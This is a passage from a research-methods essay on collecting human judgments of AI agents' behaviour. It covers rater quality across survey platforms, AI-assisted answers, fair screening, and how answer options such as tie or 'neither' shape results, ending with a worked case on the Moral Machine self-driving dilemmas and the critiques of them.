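Raters who click at random pull a result towards an even split. If 70% of attentive raters choose agent B and 10% of all raters click at random between the two agents, B's share falls to 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%. If 40% click at random, it falls to 62%. But Mercer notes that careless people tend to choose answers near the top of a list, so an agent that always appears first could gain votes from its position alone. Researchers should therefore randomise which agent comes first.

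The number of careless raters depends heavily on the recruitment platform. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Data quality was highest on platforms with their own participants, lower on hybrid platforms, and lowest on marketplaces that combine several suppliers. These differences were several times larger than the effects of AI agents taking surveys or of people using chatbots to improve their answers. Automated responses made up 11% to 16% of responses from MTurk and at most 1% from any other platform.

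*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports on a study in which Prolific's tool for detecting AI responses correctly classified all 249 test surveys, half of them completed by AI. Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who built an AI agent that evades survey checks, objects that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

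A rival study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), found more suspicious responses. It gave respondents tests designed to tell people from AI agents. Between 6% and 41% failed, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific and about 40% on MTurk, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026).

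Failing such a test doesn't prove that a respondent is an AI. If all agents fail and online workers fail as often as the people tested in person, a 6% failure rate implies that about 3.7% of respondents were agents. If online workers are more careless than those people, the true share is lower. The two studies therefore differ by a few percentage points on Prolific, but both found MTurk much worse.

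Platform differences can be small when researchers vet workers first. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) repeated a video-quality study five times with vetted MTurk workers and five times on Prolific. The two platforms' average scores for each clip correlated at 0.94, although Prolific's raters penalised frozen frames more heavily. People probably agree more about picture quality than about whether an agent behaved sensibly, so ratings of agents may differ more between platforms.

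### Answers written by AI

A human rater may also ask a chatbot for the answer. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

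The true rate could be higher, because the count leaves out other AI services, which most of the workers also used. It could also be lower, because all 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly and may rely on it more than the average worker. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and a study with long agent logs is likely to be both.

About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved fixed-format answers such as choices and ratings. Prolific's AI detector checks only open-ended text, so it would miss a worker who asks ChatGPT whether A or B behaved more sensibly. This is especially harmful when researchers use the ratings to check an automated judge, because the judge may appear to agree with people when it is agreeing with another language model.

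Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found higher rates of suspected AI use in a five-minute survey about drones with open-ended questions. They suspected 8% of 50 Prolific workers and 84% of 49 MTurk workers. They relied mainly on signs of pasted outside text and workers' admissions of using AI, so some classifications may be wrong.

Common measures against AI use had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 Prolific workers not to use AI, they found no suspected cases, but a drop from 8% to zero in groups this small could be due to chance. On MTurk, where they disabled copying and pasting, 29% of participants gave useless answers such as "yes" to open-ended questions. Removing the fastest participants wouldn't have helped either, since suspected AI users took no less time than the others.

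### Fair screening

Researchers screen out raters who don't read the material or follow the instructions, and the number removed varies widely. Petrova and colleagues removed fewer than 1.6% of their participants, each after three warnings for low-effort messages. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), a study of ratings of AI responses, excluded about a quarter of its recruits after attention, time and quality checks. The organisers of the Minecraft contest removed 417 low-quality answers.

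A fair screen tests whether a rater has done the task, not which opinion the rater holds. In the flight example, "Which agent bought a ticket?" has one correct answer, which supporters of either agent can give. Screening with "Which agent made a mistake?" would remove people who think A acted sensibly, and B would then win partly because of the screen.

*EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark of social norms, screened raters partly on whether they could identify the best action in a scene, and 33% of 350 candidates passed. This screening may be reasonable for checking a benchmark's intended answers, but in a study of what people consider sensible, it would select raters by the judgement the study is meant to measure.

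Screens should also set a minimum standard of care instead of selecting the best performers. *Improving Data Quality via Pre-Task Participant Screening in Crowdsourced GUI Experiments* (2026) takes this approach with a short mouse or touchscreen task, but warns that such a task may exclude people with motor or visual impairments. A strict time limit for reading a trajectory could similarly exclude slow readers and people who use a screen reader.

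Failing one attention check is weak evidence that a rater is careless. Justin Sulik, a researcher interviewed by the Association for Psychological Science, says that people who are trying hard still have lapses of attention. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a dataset of preferences between AI responses, researchers removed annotators who failed two or more attention checks during training.

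### How screening changes the pool

Screening out more respondents doesn't necessarily improve the data. Mercer applied three screens to the same November 2024 survey of 11,114 American adults. Trap questions about things almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station, flagged 18% of respondents. A commercial prescreening system flagged nearly half. Matching names and addresses to a voter register excluded 64%.

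Mercer compared the screening methods by counting people who answered "yes" to at least ten of 15 unrelated questions, which hardly anyone answering honestly would do. They made up 7% of respondents before screening, 1% after the trap questions and 2% after the prescreening, but 12% after the voter matching. The matching had excluded everyone who declined to give a name and address, most of whom were genuine respondents.

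Screening can also change the make-up of a pool. The trap questions flagged people who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic white respondents. Mercer attributes this mainly to careless respondents who falsely claim to be Hispanic. If so, removing them makes the sample more accurate. But a researcher can't tell just from a group shrinking whether the screen removed genuine members or people who falsely claimed to belong.

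Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, found a clearer change in age. Workers with approval ratings of at least 95% still missed many attention checks. High ratings may not be very informative because researchers rarely reject work. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions.

MTurk's "master" workers, whom the platform selects for good performance, almost never missed a check. But their average age was 45, compared with 33 for workers recruited without any requirement. If age affects ratings of agents, as it may have affected chatbot rankings in HUMAINE, restricting a study to master workers could change the result even if every rater were careful. Comparing the two groups' answers within each age band would help separate the effect of age from that of care.

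Researchers should set the rules for removing raters before looking at the votes. They should report how many people each rule removed, broken down by group, and give the result with and without those people. Keeping every rater's individual answers also helps. Jha had to leave out one dataset because it contained only averaged scores, and another because only one person had judged each conversation. Researchers who are unsure which pool to use can have two pools judge some of the same trajectories. *BrowserArena* also used a second group of raters.

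## Choosing the answers raters may give

Raters can report only opinions that the answer options allow, so changing the options can change the result even when the raters, trajectories and question stay the same.

### Why a rater may not want to choose

A rater who has all the facts may still have one of three reasons for not picking an agent.

- The agents seem equal. The rater sees little difference between buying the cheap ticket and asking about it, and doesn't much mind either.
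- Both agents are unacceptable, or both are good. The refundable ticket was on sale and neither agent bought it. With two better trajectories, the same rater might be happy with both.
- Each agent wins on something that matters. B respected the user's condition and A got the user a seat, and the rater can't say which should count for more.

A single "tie" button combines three judgments that call for different responses. If the agents are equally good, the user can take the cheaper one. If both are unacceptable, the user should take neither. If each is better in some important way, the choice depends on the user, and a developer might add a setting for, say, how often the agent asks questions.

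Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, mathematically distinguish indifference (seeing little difference between options A and B) from conflict (being pulled toward both). Their model gives each person several priorities, each with a weight w. On each priority, B beats A by some amount d, which is negative if A is ahead. The total evidence is the sum of w × |d| over the priorities, and the net evidence for B is the sum of w × d. A person is indifferent if their total evidence falls below a threshold, and conflicted if they have enough total evidence but their net evidence is small relative to the total.

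Suppose two raters of the flight example each give a weight of 0.5 to following the instruction and 0.5 to finishing the job. Both thresholds are 0.25, a value Flanigan and Si use in some of their simulations.

- **Conflicted rater.** B is ahead by 0.8 on the instruction and A by 0.7 on the job. The total evidence is 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75 and the net evidence is 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05, well under a quarter of the total.
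- **Indifferent rater.** B is ahead by 0.1 on the instruction and the two are level on the job. The total and the net evidence are both 0.05, so the total is below the threshold.

The standard formula for a forced choice depends only on the net evidence. With the simulations' setting, the probability of choosing B is 1/(1 + e^(−10 × 0.05)), or 62%, for both raters. A researcher could not tell from their choices that one cares a great deal and the other hardly at all, however many times they answered this question.

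The model cannot represent the answer "neither". It uses only the difference between the two options, so it represents two equally terrible trajectories as indifference, just as it does two equally good ones. To say that both agents fell short, a rater has to compare each with a standard of acceptable behaviour.

Raters may also be unable to choose because they lack a fact, such as whether the airline allows free cancellation. Sometimes the missing fact lies outside the trajectory. A rater might want an agent to ask about unusual purchases but not to interrupt more than once per trip, and one booking doesn't show how often B interrupts. Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable, because what they imply for one case depends on what happens in others. They prove that the most extreme kind cannot be detected from answers to single comparisons, so adding answer options would not reveal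 it.

### What each set of options records

The table shows how six raters of the flight example might answer under four designs. Where two answers appear, the rater could reasonably give either.

| Rater's view | A or B | A, B or tie | A, B, tie, neither or can't tell | A, lean A, lean B or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking was clearly right. | B | B | B | B |
| B was slightly better. | B | B or tie | B or tie | Lean B |
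| There was little difference. | A or B | Tie | Tie | Lean A or lean B |
| Each was better in a way that matters. | A or B | Tie | Tie | Lean A or lean B |
| Both fell short, A more so. | B | B or tie | B or neither | B or lean B |
| I don't know the cancellation rules. | A or B | Tie | Can't tell | Lean A or lean B |

A forced choice records which option a rater prefers, however slight the preference, but not how strong it is or whether the rater had one at all. In the first column, three of the six raters choose B for three different reasons, and the other three might also choose B by chance.

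Adding a tie option separates some undecided raters from the rest, but raters who have a slight preference or lack information also choose it, as may have happened with the safety question in HUMAINE.

"Neither", which some forms call "both bad", records that neither agent met the rater's standard. The website Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) present both buttons as options for users who are unsure, but a person can be sure that two answers are bad. *BrowserArena* left out "both bad".

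When "neither" appears in the same list as A and B, raters who choose it cannot also report which agent was worse. The fifth rater in the table thinks that both agents failed and that A's purchase was the bigger mistake, but can report only one of those opinions. A form can avoid this problem by asking first which agent behaved more sensibly, and then whether each agent's behaviour was acceptable. The second question also lets raters report that both agents did well, which few forms allow.

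"Can't tell" lets raters report that they don't have enough evidence to decide. If many raters choose it for the flight example, the researchers can add the fare rules to the record and ask again. Chatbot Arena instead lets users continue the conversation until they can pick a winner. Raters of a finished trajectory can't do that, but researchers could let them open the full log. However, tired raters can choose "can't tell" to avoid making a judgment, and the option hides any preference they would have expressed if pressed.

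A scale with answers such as "lean B" records roughly how strong a preference is. It doesn't show why a preference is weak, since "lean B" can mean that B was slightly better or that the rater is unsure whether B was better. A four-point scale is also a forced choice, because it has no midpoint and every rater must favour A or B.

### Draws between Minecraft agents

The 2022 round of the Minecraft contest also shows how often raters of agents use a tie option. The 65 workers could choose the better of two videos or call a draw, and *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) breaks down their 3,049 answers by task.

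| Task | Answers | Draws | Share of draws | Decisive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 722 | 201 | 28% | 521 |
| Make a waterfall | 682 | 210 | 31% | 472 |
| Build a house | 731 | 320 | 44% | 411 |
| Build an animal pen | 914 | 404 | 44% | 510 |

The organisers concluded that the agents were harder to tell apart on the two building tasks, and they collected more answers for those tasks to make the rankings more stable. They needed 914 answers for the animal pen to get about as many decisive ones as they got from 722 answers for the cave.

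The organisers defined a draw as two equally valid attempts, but many of these draws may have been between two failures. On the animal pen task, the best program scored 0.28 on the contest's scale, while the two human experts scored about 2.5. A worker who watched two agents wander without building a pen could not report that both had failed. Someone deciding whether to use one of these programs therefore can't tell from a draw whether both did well or both failed.

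In the previous year's contest, about 80% of the answers were draws. Milani and colleagues point out that the raters had changed, from a small group of contractors to workers on MTurk. The agents had also changed. Those in the second contest could build on a model that could already move around the Minecraft world, which gave raters more behaviour to compare. Because both changed at once, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop in draws came from the change in raters.

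### The case for forcing a choice

Forced choices capture weak preferences, which can decide the order of closely matched agents. If 100 people rated the flight example, 25 might be sure that A was more sensible and 25 might be sure that B was. Of the other 50, 35 might slightly prefer B and 15 might slightly prefer A. A forced choice would then put B ahead by 60 to 40. If the form had a tie button and all 50 pressed it, A and B would be level at 25 each.

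Raters also differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists in Chinese painting compared pairs of paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique. The share of answers that were ties ranged from 0% to 25.7% across specialists. Each of the three five-person panels judged a different type of painting, so part of this range may come from the paintings. Raters of agents may differ by more or less than this, but if they differ at all, the number of ties in a study depends partly on who took part.

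Specialists who called more ties also tended to agree less with their group's overall ranking. Zhao and colleagues suggest that too many ties obscure real differences in quality. Another possible explanation is that a rater who calls many ties gives fewer decisive answers, which makes their own ranking less precise. Frequent ties are therefore weak evidence that a rater is careless.

A third argument for forcing a choice is that a rater paid per comparison can save time by pressing "tie" instead of weighing A's broken condition against B's interruption. Removing the "tie" option prevents this, but the rater can still choose at random.

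### The case for letting raters decline

If the 50 wavering raters in the example had no preference, they would still have to pick one of the agents. They might share a habit, such as favouring the agent that wrote more politely, and 35 of them could pick B for that reason alone. Randomising which agent comes first would not prevent this.

A forced answer also looks like an endorsement. Flanigan and Si argue that forced comparisons give a choice made under conflict or indifference the same authority as a considered judgement. A company that finds B ahead by 60 to 40 may announce that most users want agents to ask before paying, when only 25 of the 100 firmly held that view. It is also useful to know which raters are undecided, and why. Indifferent raters will accept either policy, which makes compromise easier, and conflicted raters' answers show which cases need more thought.

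The evidence that people really are undecided comes from interviews. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts from an earlier study in which 20 people each talked through three choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. They looked for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, changing one's mind mid-sentence or expressing discomfort at having to choose. Of the 20 people, 18 showed at least one sign, and 8 showed signs in at least two of their choices.

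This modestly supports adding an option. The list of signs included mild hedges such as "probably" and "I guess", which people use even when they have a view. Talking through a decision also encourages people to mention both sides, and choosing between two patients is harder than choosing between two flight-booking agents. The interviews show hesitation, but not whether the same people would have used an "undecided" button or whether their final choices were arbitrary.

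Flanigan and Si used simulations to test how arbitrary answers affect a system that learns from them. They created 40 artificial people, each with a different set of weights on five features of a candidate, and had a program estimate those weights from forced choices. When undecided, these people flipped a coin, went by their most important decisive feature, or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The estimated weights were wrong by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error.

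The average effect on decisions was smaller. When the program used its estimates to choose among five candidates, it lost an average of between 0.5% and 2.6% of the value at stake. In the worst cases it lost 17% with the most-important-feature habit, 21% with coin flips and 39% with favouritism. Coin flips did less damage than favouritism both on average and in the worst case.

In another set of simulations, the artificial people could say that they were undecided. In one setting with moderate indecision, the error in the weights after 100 questions, on a scale where the maximum is 2, was 0.014 when the program learned from undecided answers and 0.34 when it discarded them. With forced choices the error was 0.16, even though the undecided people answered exactly as the program assumed they would. An undecided answer is informative because it implies that the considerations on each side are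 nearly balanced or that none of them matters much. Letting people distinguish conflict from indifference hardly increased the speed of learning any further, though the distinction may still matter to someone reading the results.

These gains depend on assumptions that favour the extra option. The artificial people reported their indecision accurately, apart from random noise, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse the option to avoid the effort of deciding. The program also picked each question to be as informative as possible, whereas most studies of agents show a fixed set of trajectories. When indecision was extremely common, forced choices did better. The simulations are a reason to test an "undecided" option with real raters, but they don't show how much it would help.

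### Leaning answers and the cases left out

In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) studied when an agent should call a tool (an outside program such as a search engine or a booking system). For example, if a user asks again about a fare the agent looked up three hours ago, the agent can repeat its earlier answer or check again. Raters compared these two possible next steps, not the trajectories of two agents. They could choose answering directly, calling the tool, or being unsure but leaning towards one or the other.

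The researchers wrote and generated 1,864 conversations and gave each one three time gaps, which made 5,592 samples. At least five people judged each sample. The researchers scored the four answers from 0 for a firm "answer directly" to 3 for a firm "call the tool", averaged the scores, and dropped every sample with an average between 0.5 and 2.5. That left 3,016 samples, or 54%.

The samples this filter drops include cases of mild consensus and open disagreement, although Cheng and colleagues describe them all as uncertain. If five raters all lean towards answering directly, the average is 1 and the filter drops the sample, even though everyone agreed on the direction. It also drops a sample when three raters are firmly for answering and two are firmly for the tool, because the average is 1.2, though nobody was unsure. Even one firm vote for the tool against four firm votes for answering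 is enough, since 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

They report an agreement of 0.857 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They don't specify whether this covers all 5,592 samples or only the 3,016 they kept. They call it the overall agreement but give it immediately after describing the filter.

The difference matters because the filter produces high agreement by itself. If five raters picked among the four answers at random, about 4% of samples would pass the filter, and alpha calculated from the scores of those samples would be about 0.77. The real raters were not guessing, since far more than 4% of samples passed. But if 0.857 describes only the retained samples, it is weak evidence of how much people agree on when an agent should call a tool.

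The researchers discarded whole surveys from raters who repeatedly wanted a tool call after a short gap but a direct answer after a longer one. This is a sensible attention check, but it also tends to raise agreement. They also describe samples with averages below 0.5 as those where people preferred the tool, which contradicts their scoring, so it is unclear whether people preferred the tool in 1,112 of the retained samples or in the other 1,904.

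Dropping unclear cases is reasonable when the aim is to test agents on questions with a settled answer. None of the 18 models that Cheng and colleagues tested scored above 65%, where guessing would give 50%, so the models did poorly even on cases that people found easy. The test doesn't measure how they handle the 46% of samples that were dropped.

### How to word the third answer

Researchers who let raters avoid choosing must also decide how to word that option. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's choices between two patients with those of language models. The human answers came from earlier experiments, in which some questions forced a choice and others allowed a third answer, which was always "flip a coin".

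"Flip a coin" and "I'm undecided" have slightly different meanings. A rater may choose "flip a coin" because random allocation seems fair when two patients have equally strong claims, while another may be undecided but refuse to leave someone's life to chance. The phrase would make little sense in the flight example, where nothing is being allocated.

Dickerson and colleagues then tried four other wordings, but only on language models:

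- "Both patients deserve the kidney"
- "Neither patient deserves the kidney"
- "Both patients are too similar"
- "I need more information"

The models rarely chose the third answer under any wording, though the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it. People never saw these four versions, so the experiment can't show whether they would respond differently to "too similar" and "neither deserves". None of the four wordings describes a conflict, in which each patient has the stronger claim on different grounds.

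Researchers could test this by randomly assigning raters of AI agents to forms whose third answer reads "There was little difference", "Neither was acceptable" or "Each was better in a way that matters", and comparing how often raters choose each version. If the rates are similar, raters are probably using the third answer to avoid choosing between the other two and paying little attention to its wording.

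### Matching the options to the purpose

An answer option is worth including if researchers would act differently when raters choose it. For example, a developer comparing two agents needs to know if both failed when the release could still be delayed, so "neither" is worth offering. That option is of little use if the developer will release one of the agents regardless. The table applies this rule to the main uses of ratings.

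| Purpose | Answers to "Which behaved more sensibly?" | Further question |
|---|---|---|
| Rank closely matched agents | A or B, in random order | How sure are you? |
| Decide whether any agent is good enough | A, B or tie | Was A's behaviour acceptable? Was B's? |
| Learn what people consider sensible | A, B, "little difference", "each was better in a way that matters" or "can't tell" | What decided it for you? |
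| Train a reward model | A, lean A, lean B, B or "can't tell" | None |
| Check an automated judge | The same answers that the judge can give | None |

For ranking, researchers can ask raters how sure they are, as Devlin and colleagues did. This keeps the weak preferences and shows how much the result depends on them. When training a model, developers can give firm answers more weight than leaning ones. Cheng and colleagues did this by basing the required margin between the two actions on how far the average score was from the midpoint.

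An automated judge and the people it is compared with need the same options. If the judge can call a tie and the people can't, every tie it calls will count as an error, even when the people split evenly between the two agents.

Researchers who are unsure which options they need should offer the more detailed set in a pilot and store each answer under its own label. They can later combine "little difference" and "neither" into one category, but they can't separate the two if raters had only a "tie" button.

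## A worked case: letting people say that self-driving cars should treat everyone equally

In 2018, researchers reported that people around the world wanted self-driving cars to spare the young over the old, women over men and high-status people over low-status people. Two years later, two critics asked similar questions but added the option of treating everyone equally, and most people chose it. These moral surveys asked about imaginary crashes, so nobody rated an agent's trajectory. But the critics varied the answer options while keeping the rater pool the same, which few studies of agents have done.

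### The Moral Machine

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine website in 2016. It shows visitors a self-driving car that is about to crash and can either stay on course or swerve. Each option spares one group of characters and kills another. Visitors answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" with a forced choice between the two outcomes. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports about 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people.

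Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 focus on the characters' sex, age, fitness, social status, species or number. The website also randomises whether saving a group requires a swerve, whether the groups are passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. Because several features vary at once, the researchers couldn't tell from a single choice which feature had influenced it, so they used conjoint analysis, which averages over many decisions to estimate the effect of each feature.

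The estimated effect of age was 0.49, so young characters' chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than old characters'. When one group is young and the other old, this is equivalent to choosing the young group about 75% of the time. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list other effects, including 0.51 for saving more lives, 0.35 each for high status and for crossing legally, 0.16 for fitness and 0.12 for women. The effect for women is equivalent to choosing them about 56% of the time.

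Awad and colleagues noted that the preference for the young clashed with a German ethics rule against distinguishing between people by personal features such as age. They warned of a strong backlash the first time a car sacrificed children, though they didn't argue that governments should follow public opinion.

### Adding a third answer

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that people who must choose between killing men and killing women can't say that a car should ignore sex. They replaced the crash scenarios with eight direct questions about how to program cars, one for each feature except species.

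In study 1, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of two forms. On the first, 1,129 people had two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. On the second, 1,223 people could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally. These counts exclude 647 people who failed attention checks. One check asked whether the form had offered equal treatment, a question people could answer correctly whatever their moral views.

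When people had only two options, 87.7% chose to save women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when that was added as a third option. On age, the share who chose to save the young fell from 96.1% with two options to 22.2% with three, and 77.3% chose equal treatment. Saving more lives was the only preference that still had the most support with three options, although its share fell from 99.6% to 60.0%.

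People were randomly assigned to the two forms, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain these results. Adding the extra answer barely changed the split between the original two. Of those who still chose a side on age, 98% (22.2 ÷ (22.2 + 0.5)) chose the young. People forced to choose were therefore not answering at random. Most favoured the young, but the second form suggests that many would not have wanted cars to follow that preference.

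Bigman and Gray say their two-option form reproduced the Moral Machine's results. The direction of the preferences matched, but 87.7% chose women on the form, far more than the roughly 56% who did in the crash scenarios. Someone with a slight preference for saving women will choose them whenever sex is the only difference, but may choose the men if the women are crossing illegally. A direct question can therefore turn a weak preference into a large majority. The same could happen in the flight example, where raters might agree almost unanimously that agents should ask before spending money but disagree about whether B should have asked about this ticket.

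### Changing the wording of the third answer

In study 1, equal treatment was the only option that didn't mention killing, so people may have chosen it because it sounded harmless. Bigman and Gray tested this in study 2, with 843 people. They reworded the equal treatment option to state that the car should decide whom to kill and whom to save "without considering whether it is a man or a woman", with matching wording for the other features.

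Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). Fewer (61.1%) wanted them to ignore age, and 53.1% wanted them to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. Support for saving more lives was 81.6%, higher than in study 1.

In study 3, 993 people chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, sex and status. Most people (89.9%) chose the first car. But this was another forced choice, and the second car combined several personal features. Neither option suited someone who wanted cars to spare children but ignore wealth, so the result doesn't show what people think about age alone.

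### The reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues agree that the method of measuring preferences can affect the result, but dispute that people generally want equal treatment. They point out that the third option in study 1 could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Study 2 used wording between these two extremes, and the share of equality answers fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Awad and colleagues also argue that direct questions encourage people to give socially acceptable answers.

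Moral Machine users could also have shown that they cared about equality by ignoring age and deciding on other grounds, such as always staying on course. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero.

This argument sets only a fairly loose limit on how many people could have ignored age. Someone who ignores age counts as 0 in the average effect, and someone who always saves the young counts as 1. With an average of 0.49, up to 51% of decisions could have ignored age, if the other 49% all favoured the young. For sex, where the effect was 0.12, the maximum is 88%, so a large majority of the Moral Machine's participants could have ignored it. The Moral Machine's data on age conflict with the 77% and 61% who chose equality in Bigman and Gray's first two studies, unless the groups had different views or people use age in scenarios while rejecting it as a rule.

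The reply also presents new evidence from a page that Moral Machine users could open after 13 dilemmas. The page had one slider for each of the nine features. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and users could set it to the midpoint to value both equally. The midpoint had no written description, so it could not sound better than the other options by leaving out the word "kill".

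The researchers analysed the sliders of 585,531 users. Most users still favoured saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old and people crossing legally over people crossing illegally. For sex, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, the most common setting was equality, which fits the weak effects in the scenarios. The sliders and scenarios clearly differed only on social status, where users had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios but set the slider to equality. Awad and colleagues concede that these users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on the bias in their earlier choices.

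### How far the reply succeeds

The share of equality answers fell between studies 1 and 2. On age, it fell from 77.3% to 61.1%, which is too large a drop to be chance. The change in wording, the change in raters or both could explain the drop. Study 1 recruited through Prolific in the United States and Britain, with samples roughly matched to each country's population by age, sex and ethnicity. Study 2 recruited Americans through MTurk, and their average age was 35.

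Changing both at once is less of a problem when the result stays the same. In both studies, more than 90% of people wanted cars to ignore sex. Probably neither change mattered much for that question, though the two could have cancelled out.

A different weakness of the sliders is that each one started at an estimate of the user's preference, based on that user's earlier decisions. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that users may have been reluctant to contradict those decisions. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed each slider using only the people who had moved it, but the starting position may still have influenced how far those people moved it. Giving some users random starting positions would have measured this influence.

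But starting positions probably don't explain the whole pattern. Status and crossing legally had effects of the same size in the scenarios, so their sliders probably started about equally far from the middle on average. Users then moved the status slider to equal treatment but kept a preference for people who crossed legally. They were evidently willing to correct some of their earlier choices, so their preference for the young is less likely to be just an attempt to stay consistent with those choices.

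The two sides also had different aims. Awad and colleagues wanted to predict how the public would react to a car's decisions, and a person may be angry about a child's death even after endorsing a rule that ignores age. Bigman and Gray asked what rules people would choose for cars. They point out that forcing people to choose between black and white victims might reveal racial bias, but it wouldn't show that people want racist cars. Awad and colleagues also say people's preferences may still be inconsistent and unsettled, in which case no format would reveal a single true answer.

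### What "equal" might mean

Respondents may also have understood equal treatment in different ways. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair distinguish ignoring personal features from choosing at random. If the car must kill either one person or three, choosing at random would kill the three half the time, but someone who thinks every life counts equally may conclude that the car should save the three. This ambiguity may be one reason 39.7% chose the equality option on the question about numbers in study 1 but only 17.9% did in study 2.

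Bigman later joined two of these critics to test the idea. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that most people who choose "equal" want impartiality, meaning that personal features don't influence the decision. But impartiality only rules out certain reasons, so a car also needs a rule for what to do. For example, if a car is heading towards a woman and could swerve and kill a man instead, impartiality rules out deciding by sex but doesn't settle whether the car should swerve.

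- **Inaction.** The car stays on course and kills the woman.
- **Random choice.** Each has a 50% chance of dying.
- **Alternation.** The car kills whichever of the two was spared the last time this situation arose.

All three rules ignore sex, but only random choice gives both people the same chance in this crash. The researchers showed 102 people dilemmas about age, sex and status, each with one of these rules as the third option. People chose the third option 76% of the time when it was inaction, 67% when it was random choice and 61% when it was alternation. Inaction may have been popular partly because some people object to swerving into anyone, whether or not they care about impartiality.

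Answers depended more on the feature (sex, status or age) than on the rule. Averaged over the three rules, 90% of answers favoured the impartial option on sex and 74% on status, but only 41% did on age, where the other 59% favoured saving the child. With 102 participants, the figure for age is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, but it is well below the 77% and 61% in Bigman and Gray's studies. The participants and the wording had both changed again, so the lower figure doesn't show that stating the rule reduced support for equality.

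Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, had also offered random choice as an explicit option. They asked 389 Americans about a car that must kill either one pedestrian or two. Two-thirds chose to save the two, and 30.6% chose a random draw. Another 372 people considered a hospital algorithm that had to choose between a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival and a 59-year-old with an 85% chance, and 51.1% of them chose the draw. A random draw may be more appealing when each side has a different kind of claim, although the scenarios also differed in other ways.

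Some people choose a random draw even when their decision has real consequences. In a laboratory experiment by the same researchers, students decided whether one person or two others would lose their earnings. When the losses were real, 46% of 50 students let a computer decide at random, compared with 35% of 52 when the losses were hypothetical. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance.

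### Which conclusions depend on the format

The table compares the main results. In the last column, the percentages are averages over the three rules.

| Choice | Two options | "Treat equally" added | Third option mentions killing | Sliders | Third option states a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More or fewer lives | 99.6% more | 60.0% more | 81.6% more | More | Not asked |
| Young or old | 96.1% young | 77.3% equal | 61.1% equal | Young | 59% young |
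| Law-abiding or not | Law-abiding | Equal most common | 53.1% law-abiding | Law-abiding | Not asked |
| High or low status | High status | Equal most common | 84.7% equal | Equal | 74% impartial |
| Women or men | 87.7% women | 97.9% equal | 92.6% equal | Equal | 90% impartial |

People preferred to save more lives in every format that included the question. The claim that people want cars to favour women or high-status people depends on forcing a choice, because people prefer equal treatment whenever it is an option. Both conclusions hold across different wordings, rater pools and question types.

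The results on age don't support either side's general claim. Almost nobody wants cars to save the old at the expense of the young: 3.9% chose this when given two options, and at most 0.5% did in Bigman and Gray's surveys with three. But whether most people want cars to favour the young or ignore age depends on how researchers ask and perhaps on whom they ask. The same is true of whether most people want cars to favour those who obey the law.

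Researchers still use the 2018 results as a standard for AI systems. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives language models 10,000 scenarios, estimates the same nine effects, and scores each model by its Euclidean distance from the 2018 human results.

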